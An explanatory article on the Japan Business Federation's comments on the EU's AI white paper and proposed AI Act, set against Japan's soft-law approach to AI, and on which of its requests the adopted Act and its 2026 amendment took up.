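# Keidanren's comments on the EU AI Act and foreign AI regulation

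## Keidanren, Japan's soft-law approach and the EU's AI law

Keidanren (the Japan Business Federation) is the country's largest business federation and represents its big companies and industry associations at home and abroad. Between June 2020 and August 2021, it sent the European Commission three sets of comments on plans for a general law on artificial intelligence. Those plans became the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others and applies to many companies outside Europe. Japan had no such law when Keidanren wrote, and its government steered AI mostly through guidelines. Keidanren hoped that Europe would also rely more on guidelines, or at least regulate more narrowly and clearly.

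### Who Keidanren speaks for

As of 1 April 2026, Keidanren's members included 1,580 companies, 103 national industry associations and the regional economic organisations of all 47 prefectures. Keidanren's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) gives 1,444 companies and 109 associations for April 2020, shortly before the first EU comments. The federation was founded in August 1946 to help rebuild the economy after the war. It took its present form in 2002, when it merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that dealt with labour relations.

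Some of these companies develop AI, and many more buy it. The list of committee chairs that Keidanren (2026) published in June includes executives from a life insurer, an airline, a shipping line and the telecoms group NTT. A rule that moves responsibility from the maker of an AI system to its user helps some members and burdens others.

Keidanren says it builds consensus in the business community and then takes the result to politicians, officials, unions and foreign governments. Its policy committees and the groups under them do the drafting. For AI, the group was the AI Utilization Strategy Task Force, part of the Committee on Digital Economy. The task force is named at the top of Keidanren's first EU submission, *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). It was still issuing opinions in 2023, when it published Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs*.

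*Japan Business Federation*, on the reference site Lingua Sinica, calls Keidanren Japan's most powerful business lobby and says it reaches government through formal proposals. Keidanren's AI work fits that description. *AI活用戦略* (2019), the Japanese text of its AI strategy, was handed out at a Cabinet Secretariat meeting. In October 2021, a Keidanren official presented the strategy and the EU comments to the communications ministry, which put the slides, *AIの活用に関する経団連の考え方* ("Keidanren's thinking on the use of AI"; Yamada, 2021), on its website.

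### The 2019 strategy

Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) came out on 19 February 2019, a year to the day before the Commission's white paper. It is mainly a plan for getting Japanese companies to use AI, and regulation takes up little of it. But the later comments to Brussels measure the EU's plans against it. It has five principles, which Yamada explained to the ministry roughly as follows:

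1. Use AI to achieve "Society 5.0 for SDGs". Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a society that joins digital systems and the physical world to solve social problems, and the SDGs are the United Nations' development goals. Keidanren regards this as a duty of those who have the technology.
2. Develop AI for diversity and inclusion, so that it supports people with different ways of life.
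3. Make society, industry and companies "AI-Ready". Companies that adopt AI blindly will not get its full benefit.
4. Develop "Trusted Quality AI", with fairness, transparency, privacy and security, and set up standards and organisations for running it.
5. Promote a proper understanding of AI, which is neither something to fear nor a cure for everything.

Keidanren directed its call for readiness at companies, individuals and institutions. For companies, it drew up a five-level scale covering management, specialists, ordinary employees, and systems and data. For individuals, it wanted better training of researchers and engineers, including double degrees that pair AI with a field such as medicine or law, and basic AI literacy for everyone else. For institutions, it asked, among other things, that governments open their data in standard formats and that companies find ways to share and reuse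 trained models.

The institutional part also contains the "Trusted Quality AI ecosystem", Keidanren's term for arrangements to assure users of the quality of AI and the data behind it. Keidanren wants developers to consider privacy, security and human rights from the design stage, tell users about the characteristics of AI, and research explainable AI, meaning systems whose results people can understand. On liability, Keidanren emphasizes agreements between the parties, backed by better insurance and investigation of what went wrong.

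Keidanren's approach relied mainly on companies, their contract partners and their insurers. Law had a role chiefly in balancing the use and protection of personal data and in managing rights over data, and Keidanren wanted to explore legal frameworks with government and users. It also had a commercial reason to care about quality. It thought Japanese companies could win in "real-world" AI, in fields like manufacturing, mobility and healthcare, where experience in integrating systems and keeping data clean on site would matter and trust would help sell products.

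Uniform duties had no place in this. In a passage from the full Japanese text that METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) quotes, Keidanren called it inappropriate for government to hold AI users accountable "across the board", without regard to how widely they use AI or what effect it has on society. (METI is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.)

Keidanren welcomed the Commission's 2020 proposal for an "ecosystem of trust" as in line with its own goal, and it welcomed the 2021 proposal for the AI Act in the same way. The agreement on aims was probably sincere, but it left open whether the company that makes an AI system or a public authority decides that the system deserves trust. Most of Keidanren's later objections concern this question.

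### Soft law in Japan up to 2021

The law firm Baker McKenzie defines soft law as non-binding guidelines, principles or frameworks that influence behaviour without the force of law.

Japan began drafting AI principles early. The first set listed in a chronology by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025), a Washington think tank, is a draft for research and development that the communications ministry (MIC) issued in April 2016. MIC followed with draft guidelines for research and development in July 2017, draft principles for the use of AI in July 2018 and full guidelines on use in August 2019. In March 2019, the government adopted general principles for the whole of society, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. They use the phrase "AI-Ready Society", as Keidanren had a month before. The seven principles include innovation and fair competition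 as well as privacy, security and fairness.

These general principles proved hard to apply. According to METI's expert group, members of one industry association tried to turn AI principles into internal rules and concluded that they needed something more practical between the two. METI responded with its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*, published on 9 July 2021, which were also voluntary.

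Japan's binding rules on AI came from statutes written for other purposes. Hiroki Habuka gives examples in CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*. Firms that use algorithms for high-speed securities trading must register with the government, manage their risks and keep records. Large online malls and app stores must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings. METI's expert group points to medicine, where only doctors may practise, so the doctor is responsible for the final decision even when an AI system helped with the diagnosis. Japan also changed some laws to allow uses of AI. Since 2020, for example, its traffic laws have allowed cars to drive themselves under certain conditions. But no statute restricted AI in general, and Habuka, in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, sees no dramatic change in this policy since around 2016. Even the AI law that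 parliament passed in May 2025 carries no monetary penalties, as the law firm White & Case notes in *AI Watch*.

METI's expert group made the fullest official case for Japan's soft-law approach in July 2021. It found binding requirements across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment", mainly because lawmakers cannot keep up with AI and detailed rules written for today's systems may block better ones. The group preferred to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them, partly because companies hold most of the information a regulator would need.

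The group also argued that a technology's benefits and harms depend on how it is used. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone protects the owner, who knows about it and can switch it off, but the same technology in cameras all over a city monitors people who never agreed to it. A rule aimed at the technology would affect both uses. The group thought existing regulators in fields such as cars and healthcare understood safety better than a new AI regulator would.

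Some of the evidence for this came from comments that companies and associations had sent to the Commission. The group used them as a guide to industry opinion and quoted Keidanren's 2020 submission on the protection of trade secrets. It based its finding on the views of industry and on efforts to educate consumers. Companies that a law would bind are not the best judges of whether the public needs it, but the group also included consumer representatives and lawyers, and it published its interim report for public comment.

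Voluntary rules bind only the companies that choose to follow them, and METI's group conceded much of this objection. It wrote that companies might have too little incentive to use the guidelines, and it could suggest only publicity and perhaps extra points in government procurement. For monitoring, it had in mind a survey of how many companies used them. Guidelines also do little for someone an AI system has already harmed. Under Japanese civil law, the victim generally has to show negligence, which is hard when nobody can trace why the system did what it did. The Product Liability Act eases the burden of proof, but Habuka points out that it covers only tangible objects. It may therefore apply to a robot but not to the program that runs it.

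Defenders reply that guidance has more influence in Japan than its legal status suggests. The International Bar Association, in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, describes an administrative tradition of often choosing "regulation by guidance" over punishment. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* credits this influence to close cooperation between government and industry and to social accountability. Some evidence supports this view. Japanese companies have dropped AI projects after public criticism, mainly over privacy, and not necessarily because the projects broke any rule. Some companies told METI's group that they would have to treat a voluntary checklist as an obligation in practice.

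This account seems to fit well-known companies with a reputation to lose, such as many Keidanren members, better than small or obscure suppliers. It also assumes that the public pays attention. In a 2017 Japanese survey about robots and AI, which METI's group cites, the most common answer was that people had no specific image of them yet.

### The EU's proposal

Europe might have gone a similar way. In July 2020 the Commission still listed soft law and voluntary labels among its options, and that October fourteen member states, France, Spain and the Netherlands among them, called for soft-law solutions. The Commission decided on binding law all the same and published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Yamada summed up its four levels of risk for the Japanese ministry:

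| Risk level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A talking toy that urges children into dangerous behaviour; social scoring by public bodies; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High | AI in water, gas and electricity supply, education, hiring, credit scoring, border control and the courts | Requirements before and after sale |
| Limited | Chatbots | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
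| Minimal | Spam filters, AI in games | No specific duties |

The risk levels can overlap, even in the adopted Act. The Japanese law firm Kitahama Partners explains in *New "AI Act" Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU Entered into Force* that a high-risk system can also be subject to the transparency duties of the limited-risk group. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could well be an example.

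Most of the AI Act's obligations concern high-risk systems and their providers. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If a firm in Osaka makes software that ranks job applications and sells it to an employer in Lyon, the Osaka firm is the provider. The employer is the "deployer", which the 2021 proposal called the "user". Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the provider has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation, make sure that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and robust.

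Before a system is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets these requirements. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies that break the rules face fines. Under the proposal, authorities had to weigh the circumstances of each case when setting the amount, but Keidanren still considered the fines very high.

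These rules can apply to the Osaka firm even if it has no office in Europe. Kitahama Partners describes two ways the adopted Act reaches a Japanese company, both of which were already in the 2021 proposal in substance. The first is putting an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The second is having the system's output used in the EU, even without a sale in Europe. If the Osaka firm ran the software on its own computers in Japan and the employer in Lyon used only the resulting ranking, the firm could still fall under the law.

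Cars, one of Japan's main exports, were a partial exception. METI's group noted that the proposal would not apply directly to them because they have their own approval rules, but that the EU would take the proposal's requirements into account when it next wrote those rules.

The main dates, with Keidanren's submissions among them, are these:

- **19 February 2020:** the Commission publishes its white paper on AI, which proposes binding rules for high-risk uses.
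- **10 June 2020:** Keidanren comments on the white paper. It makes a second submission in September.
- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposes the law.
- **August 2021:** Keidanren gives its opinion on the proposal.
- **12 July 2024:** the adopted AI Act appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.

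## The 2020 comments: guidelines before law

Keidanren submitted comments on the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 10 June 2020, during a consultation that ran from 19 February to 14 June. The comments went through the white paper almost page by page. Keidanren agreed that rules should depend on risk, but thought the Commission was moving too early. It argued that AI was still developing and had no precise, widely accepted definition, and that hasty rules could hold back useful systems. For the time being, it wanted guidelines instead of new regulations.

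Keidanren also found the Commission's description of AI too broad. The Commission had named "data" and "algorithms" as the main elements of AI. Keidanren thought this covered many ordinary information systems, including some whose logic people can follow.

### AI as a tool

Keidanren called AI "simply a tool" and argued that risk comes from how people use it and from the users themselves, not from the technology. It therefore said the EU should define "high-risk applications" and "high-risk users", and teach people to use AI properly. It considered defining and regulating high-risk AI "premature" because developers might avoid the fields the definition covered, and society would then lose AI's potential benefits in those fields.

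Much of this was already the European Commission's position. Its white paper proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector and from its particular use. A hospital's appointment system, for example, would normally stay outside the rules even if healthcare were a listed sector. The exceptions were recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), which would always count as high-risk. These are also uses of AI, so the Commission and Keidanren hardly differed on whether to regulate the technology or its uses.

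They differed more on who should carry the duties. Keidanren did not want responsibility to lie only with developers and service providers, and asked the Commission to consider the obligations of those who receive the service. The Commission wanted to give each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, which could well be the deployer. But it also saw risks that arise during development, and gave an example of a system that produces worse results for women because it was trained mainly on data from men. A hospital that buys such a system and uses it carefully has not caused the problem and may be unable to detect it. The tool argument does not adequately cover this case. Keidanren also did not explain how a regulator would recognise a "high-risk user".

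The other real disagreement was about timing. Keidanren wanted the Commission to look for gaps in existing law first, and to consider new rules only as one option. It said any later regulation should follow pilot projects and close dialogue with industry, and apply only to AI with "truly serious risks". It also wanted a way to try out extremely high-performing, high-risk systems under some supervision. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Accompanying the Proposal for a Regulation* (2021) later included a similar plan for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies would test new systems under the authorities' supervision but without any exemption from the law.

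### Training data and human oversight

The European Commission was considering requiring high-risk systems to be trained on data that covered all situations relevant to safety and sufficiently represented groups such as women and ethnic minorities. Keidanren answered that "sufficiently representative" is very hard to define and that companies cannot avoid biased data in practice. It wanted the use of unbiased data to be only recommended. It also said developers should be allowed to use biased data if they reduced the bias by other means, such as through the algorithm.

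Keidanren's request about corrected data is reasonable. The Commission wanted to prevent discriminatory outcomes, and if hiring software treats men and women fairly after correction, the bias in the original data matters much less. A law could require fair outcomes and let developers choose how to achieve them. A recommendation, however, would also let developers leave biased data uncorrected.

Keidanren sometimes argued against more than the Commission had proposed. It called data requirements that "guarantee" the prevention of a crisis unrealistic, but the Commission had written of "reasonable assurances". It also objected that people can hardly understand the capabilities and limits of deep learning systems. But the Commission mainly wanted to know a system's purpose, operating conditions and expected accuracy, which a provider can state without explaining the model's inner workings. Other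 technical objections were stronger. For example, some systems use random numbers in training, so a sound system could fail a requirement that results be reproducible.

On human oversight, Keidanren feared that too much human involvement would delay the use of AI, especially where machines communicate directly with each other. It proposed waiving the requirement where an AI system's checks of its own actions had proved "less biased or more accurate" than checks by people. Doing the task itself better than a person would not be enough. The condition is still loose, because a system whose self-checks were more accurate but also more biased would meet it. Keidanren did not say who would judge the evidence.

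The Commission wanted oversight to protect human autonomy as well as to improve accuracy, and gave the example of an application for social security benefits that only a person may reject. Even if a system is accurate on average, someone it wrongly turns down needs a person with the power to change the decision. The waiver makes more sense for industrial machines that exchange data without making decisions about people.

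Keidanren proposed a second waiver for systems whose design eliminates the risk. This differed little from the Commission's position. The Commission had already said that the type and degree of oversight could vary, and it counted limits built into the design as a form of oversight, such as making a driverless car stop when visibility is too low for its sensors.

Facial recognition was more contentious. Keidanren opposed uniform regulation of its use in public places for purposes such as immigration procedures and crime prevention, even where people had not consented to it. The Commission pointed out that EU data protection law already allowed remote identification only where it was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. Part of the dispute may have been a misunderstanding. The Commission classed automated passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with one stored image,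 as "authentication" rather than "remote identification". Keidanren found the distinction unclear and asked for examples.

### Checks before sale

The European Commission wanted an objective conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on sale, possibly with checks of its algorithms and training data. Keidanren expected delays and doubted that the authorities would have enough qualified staff. It asked the Commission to consider self-assessment by developers and service providers, and preferred a joint scheme in which government and business would evaluate companies' voluntary measures.

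This request had wide support among companies. Business respondents to the consultation most favored a combination of checks before and after sale. Their second choice was self-assessment, ahead of assessment by an outside body. By April 2021 the European Commission planned to let providers check many high-risk systems themselves. It kept outside assessment for remote biometric identification in public places and for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

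Keidanren also worried about trade secrets. It wanted authorities to give a clear reason whenever they asked for information, and to ask only for the minimum. The Commission had already promised to protect confidential information where necessary. In its comments on record-keeping, Keidanren accepted that authorities might obtain such information if they handled it carefully, but in those on conformity assessment it wrote that disclosure "should not include confidential information". Keidanren counted algorithms and the details of data sets among a company's competitive secrets, so this exclusion would make it hard for an outside assessor to examine the parts of a system most likely to be at fault.

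### Re-training and the position of foreign companies

The European Commission suggested that if a system failed its assessment, for example because of its training data, the company could fix it "by re-training the system in the EU". Keidanren objected to the words "in the EU" because it feared they could lead to "performance demands" on foreign companies, meaning conditions such as using local content or handing over technology. It argued that the EU should therefore not regulate how or where a company re-trains its system.

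Keidanren had the better argument about where re-training should take place. A model re-trained in Osaka on suitable data is no more dangerous than one re-trained on the same data in Lyon, and a requirement to re-train in the EU could force a company to move data, equipment or know-how there. The Commission offered re-training in the EU only as an example, but an example in a white paper can easily end up in a law. Keidanren's objection to any rule on methods is weaker, because a regulator may need to make a company fix a particular fault in the data.

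These details mattered to foreign companies because the Commission already planned to bind them too and spoke openly of exporting European values. In return, Keidanren asked for two kinds of mutual recognition. It wanted a quality label earned in one country to count in another. It also hoped that countries with advanced AI would conclude more mutual recognition agreements on testing, since the Commission was willing to accept assessments by bodies outside the EU where such an agreement existed. A Japanese provider could then have its system assessed in Japan.

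Keidanren also asked the EU to hear companies from outside Europe before the rules became binding, and to allow for changes in response. The consultation was already open to these companies, and answers came from Japan, India, Brazil and many other countries. But the law did not exist yet, so nobody could comment on its details. The Japanese version, *欧州委員会“White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”への意見* (2020), makes it clearer that Keidanren was asking for a further hearing, because it includes the word *aratamete* ("anew").

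### The September comments

The Commission published a list of options on 23 July 2020 and invited comments until 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). Keidanren replied on the last day. The table lists its answers, taken from its *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020).

| Commission's option | Keidanren's answer |
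|---|---|
| Soft law led by industry | Effective where existing rules do not reach |
| Voluntary label | No specific comment |
| Law for remote biometric identification only | Clarify the terms first, and write practical guidelines |
| Law for high-risk AI | Proceed step by step, use international definitions of risk and rely on each sector's existing rules |
| Law for all AI | "Inappropriate" |
| Combination of these | Choose between soft law and existing rules for each technology and sector |

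Keidanren opposed a law for all AI, arguing that uniform requirements would only add to the cost of the many systems that pose no danger to safety or fundamental rights, such as those that optimise production or energy use. The US privacy group EPIC wanted such a law, and its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) recommended duties and consumer rights for all uses of AI. The Commission agreed with Keidanren and later called such a law disproportionate, but its white paper had already leaned towards regulating high-risk uses.

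Keidanren preferred soft law for anything beyond existing rules, and still thought it was too early to define high-risk AI. The Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE) was more accommodating. It supported the Commission's risk-based approach and recommended regulating only high-risk AI, with industry working out the detailed requirements through soft law.

Keidanren also wanted the Commission to pay attention to contracts, in which companies can settle their rights and obligations flexibly. This works for a software firm and the employer that buys its product, but the job applicant whom the software ranks, and whose rights the Commission was trying to protect, is not a party to the contract. On fundamental rights, Keidanren called corporate self-governance "particularly important" but did not explain what would happen when a company governed itself badly.

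But Keidanren also saw advantages in law. It welcomed the discussion of a harmonised framework because companies want to know their legal position, legal backing makes AI products more credible, and one set of rules costs less to follow than many. It complained that doubts about how to prove compliance had already harmed many business negotiations. These wishes are hard to reconcile with its preference for soft law, which is flexible partly because it leaves much unsettled.

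Keidanren also warned that even if all EU countries had the same rules, companies that operate worldwide would face higher costs if those rules differed from international ones. This is plausible, since a company might have to document and test the same system twice. But in 2020 there was little binding international law on AI for the EU to follow. The European Commission later based its definition of AI on that of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and described its requirements as largely consistent with international principles. Shared principles help align the content of the rules, but companies can still face different paperwork in each market.

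### Why the Commission chose binding law

The European Commission's first reason was that AI makes existing law hard to enforce. When nobody can see how a system reached a decision, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove discrimination, and an authority may be unable to check for it. The Commission also saw gaps in the law. EU product safety rules generally did not cover services, barely addressed products that change after sale, and were unclear on whether they covered software sold on its own.

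The Commission also wanted to protect the single market. It expected that without binding EU rules, national governments would act separately and companies would face several sets of rules. Malta had introduced a voluntary certification system for AI, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation.

In its 2021 assessment, the European Commission compared binding law with a voluntary label. Companies that used the label would have to meet its requirements and would face sanctions for false claims, which made it stricter than most soft law. The Commission still expected the label to achieve too little, because no provider of a high-risk system would have to apply for it and people could remain exposed to the worst risks. The label also would not settle how existing law applied to AI, and some governments might legislate anyway. The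 Commission also thought that people trust legal requirements they can enforce in court more than voluntary promises. These were forecasts about a scheme that did not yet exist, but the point about high-risk providers hardly depends on forecasting, because a company with a bad system has the least reason to volunteer.

One of the Commission's examples is less convincing. In June 2020, after complaints of discrimination, IBM stopped selling facial recognition systems, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The Commission took this as a sign that public distrust could shrink an unregulated market. A supporter of soft law could reply that the companies had responded to public pressure without any new law.

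Science|Business reported that 42% of respondents to the white paper consultation supported a new framework, another 33% thought changes to existing legislation could be enough, and only 3% were content with current law. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed with limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are a poor guide to general opinion, but they suggest that many companies could accept a narrow law.

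The Commission thought the cost would be bearable. It estimated that by 2025 a typical provider would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system to meet the requirements, in addition to an assumed €170,000 to develop it. Having the system assessed would cost extra, and a deployer might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures are averages from a model, and they exclude the cost of companies launching products late in Europe or not at all, which Keidanren also feared.

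The Commission's preferred option was binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Keidanren had wanted soft law wherever existing rules left a gap, even for high-risk uses.

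## The August 2021 opinion and what the adopted law did with it

Keidanren commented on the proposed AI Act on 6 August 2021, the last day of the Commission's feedback period. By then the EU had chosen binding law, so Keidanren no longer argued for guidelines instead. *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* asked mostly for clearer terms and narrower duties, with guidelines to explain them. Keidanren warned that vague definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI could discourage investment in Europe and hold back new AI companies. It also repeated its 2020 requests for waivers from human oversight.

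The European Parliament and Council adopted the final text, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Keidanren got at least part of what it wanted on most points.

### A video made outside the EU

The proposal covered providers and users in other countries whenever the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Keidanren wanted to know what duties would follow from this rule, and gave the example of a video that a company outside the EU makes with AI. It did not ask the EU to drop the rule.

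Lawmakers kept the rule in 2024 and again in 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. If a studio in Osaka makes an advertisement with a video generator and a French broadcaster shows it, the Act can apply to both the studio, as deployer, and the generator's provider, even if nobody has ever sold the generator in the EU.

Making advertisements is not a high-risk use, so most of the Act's requirements do not apply. If the video is a "deep fake", meaning that it looks like real people, places or events and could pass for genuine, the studio must disclose that AI made it, as the proposal already required. The adopted Act softens this duty for obviously creative or fictional works, but adds a requirement that providers mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The generator's provider could therefore have to mark even a cartoon, and may not know that it was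 broadcast in France. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The duties are now fairly clear, but who has them is less so. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article on the website of the law firm White & Case, points out that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 refers only to output that "is used" there. If the studio made its advertisement for Japan and a stranger reposted it in France, the studio would be outside the law under the preamble's wording but possibly inside it under Article 2's. Courts can use a preamble to interpret an article, but not to override it.

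The EU had a good reason for the output rule. Without it, the employer in Lyon could avoid the Act by having the Osaka firm rank its job applicants in Japan. This reason applies much less to a video that someone else brings to Europe. A test of intention would separate the two cases, since the Osaka firm knows its rankings are going to Lyon.

### Advice and representation

Keidanren wanted industries outside the EU to take part in discussions at the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board and at international standards bodies. It also wanted industry representatives and AI specialists to be members of the Board.

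Under the adopted Act, the Board has one representative from each member state and none from companies. Companies can instead join a separate advisory forum, whose membership the Commission must balance among industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. The forum has no places reserved for companies from outside the EU. Keeping companies off the Board is easy to defend, because the Board coordinates the authorities that enforce the law against them.

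Keidanren had more success with its request that authorities advise companies. It feared that conformity assessment would become a barrier for foreign companies, and wanted to let them consult the authorities in advance and obtain public certification. It also proposed a service that would decide whether a particular system was high-risk and publish its decisions in a database.

The adopted Act tells the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. National authorities may also give advice. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes an online compliance checker and a form for sending questions to a team of experts. But the help desk's answers are not binding decisions, and providers still have to classify their own systems. Published decisions would have given companies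 more certainty and let the public see how authorities apply the law. Making those decisions would also have required many qualified officials, and Keidanren itself had doubted in 2020 that the authorities would have enough.

### Subliminal techniques

The proposal banned AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Yamada gave the Japanese ministry the example of an AI system that finds the inaudible sound frequency most effective at keeping truck drivers at the wheel for longer. Keidanren wanted the ban to cover only deliberate use of such techniques. It worried about films, games and commercials that might have subliminal effects by accident.

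Lawmakers moved in the opposite direction. The proposal had covered techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, which suggests intention, while the adopted ban covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting it. The ban is still narrow because the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the preamble, common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Most games and commercials therefore probably fall outside the ban, whatever their makers intended.

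The wider ban makes sense for AI in particular because a system trained to maximise sales or viewing time may find a manipulative technique that nobody at the company chose or noticed. Under Keidanren's version, the company could truthfully say it had not acted deliberately, even though people had been harmed.

### The high-risk class

Keidanren thought the high-risk class was too broad and wanted the EU to look at individual uses and their actual risks. It raised several cases:

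- home cameras that detect fires, watch babies or guard against burglars
- diagnostic AI that helps engineers maintain safety equipment but leaves the decision to them
- AI in water, gas or electricity supply, where backup equipment reduces the danger from a fault
- a shop's system for tracking the overall flow of customers without identifying anyone

The shop's system probably would not have counted as remote biometric identification even under the proposal, which defined the term as identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database.

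Lawmakers made a large concession on the list of high-risk uses. A provider can now treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but it judges its own product, so much depends on its honesty. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the Osaka firm could not use it for software that evaluates job applicants.

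The exception does not apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Such AI can be high-risk because it is a "safety component", a term Keidanren had asked the EU to define more clearly. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the definition "does not provide the necessary clarity" and narrowed it. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

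A camera's fire detector clearly has a safety function, unlike a feature that recognises the family cat. But a safety function makes a product's AI high-risk only if the product also requires an outside conformity assessment. Since 2026, an assessment required only because of risks such as radio interference no longer counts, which could help makers of wireless cameras.

Keidanren's argument about diagnostic AI is weaker than it looks, because an engineer may never inspect a lift's brake if the system wrongly reports that it is sound. The human decision then adds little protection. The argument about backup equipment is better, because an independent brake still stops the lift when the AI is wrong. However, the Act does not automatically exempt systems with such backups.

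### Training data

The proposal required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Keidanren asked what this meant and wanted realistic duties that companies could prove they had met.

The adopted text is more realistic. As the law firm CMS summarises it, the data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Keidanren was right about the original wording. Hardly any large data set is free of errors, so, read literally, the rule would have put nearly every provider in breach and authorities could have picked whom to punish. But the new wording is no easier to verify, because it is harder for a company to prove that it removed as many errors as possible than to count them.

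Keidanren also wanted to delete the duty to consider the place where a system will be used. It argued that the duty would make it hard to train systems on the same data worldwide, and that assessing local characteristics could introduce bias. Lawmakers kept the duty and added "contextual" features to those that providers must consider.

They had good reason to. If the Osaka firm trained its hiring software only on the careers of people in Japan, the software might misjudge French qualifications or treat an ordinary French career as unusual, and good average results in Japan would not reveal the problem. The duty also applies only as far as the system's purpose requires, so a system that inspects identical machine parts may need no local data.

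### When users alter or misuse a system

Keidanren thought providers would bear too much responsibility for what their customers did. It wanted relief for providers that had checked the risks with due care, and for those that suffered a malicious attack despite adequate security. It also thought users who ignored a provider's warnings should be responsible for the results. In its main example, a customer turns a lawful product into a prohibited one without the provider's involvement.

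The proposal already contained some of this relief in an article that Keidanren did not comment on. A user who substantially modified a high-risk system or changed its purpose would become its provider, replacing the original provider. The adopted Act extends the rule to anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the employer in Lyon adapted a general writing tool to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties.

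The original provider must still give the new provider information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment describes this help in more detail and allows fines for providers that refuse to give it.

Keidanren's main example falls under the Act's bans, which cover using prohibited AI as well as selling it, so the customer would break the law directly. The European Parliament and Council also defined the provider's responsibility for two bans added in 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. This comes close to the due-care test that Keidanren wanted for providers in general.

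Providers of high-risk systems did not get such a general exemption. Deployers must follow the instructions, but providers must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This division is sensible because, if the Osaka firm expects busy employers to reject the lowest-ranked applicants without reading their applications, it can redesign the software, which would probably achieve much more than a warning in the manual.

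Keidanren also wanted providers to explain only the risks they had foreseen themselves, because companies differ in what they can foresee. This would have rewarded carelessness, since a company that looked for fewer risks would have had fewer to explain. Lawmakers kept an objective test but narrowed it from the proposal's "foreseeable" risks to "reasonably foreseeable" ones. Providers must analyse these risks and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible.

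### Source code

The proposal gave authorities access to a high-risk system's source code if they needed it to assess conformity and gave their reasons. Keidanren opposed this entirely. It repeated its 2020 concern about competitive secrets and said contracts or security concerns might prevent disclosure. It also thought customers might avoid AI if they feared that authorities would see their data. Keidanren said authorities with suspicions should first ask the company to explain.

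Lawmakers made access to source code a last resort. Under *Article 74*, as shown on the European Commission's page of the consolidated Act, an authority may access the code only if it needs it to assess conformity and has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. It must also keep what it learns confidential. Keidanren got the order of steps it wanted, but not the ban.

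A complete ban would have forced authorities to rely on explanations from the company under suspicion. The dispute over code may matter less than it seems, because much of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from its training data. Authorities can get full access to that data, where relevant and necessary for their work, without first trying other checks.

Keidanren also argued that Article 73 of the Japan-EU Economic Partnership Agreement "clearly prohibits" demands for source code. The correct number is Article 8.73. The Japanese version of the opinion cites Chapter 8, but the English version leaves it out. The article's first paragraph supports Keidanren, because it bars each side from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code of software owned by a person of the other side.

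But the article does not affect demands for code to remedy breaches of competition law or to protect intellectual property, and it allows certain measures in government procurement. The agreement's general exceptions also apply. They allow measures necessary to protect health or public order, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised trade barriers.

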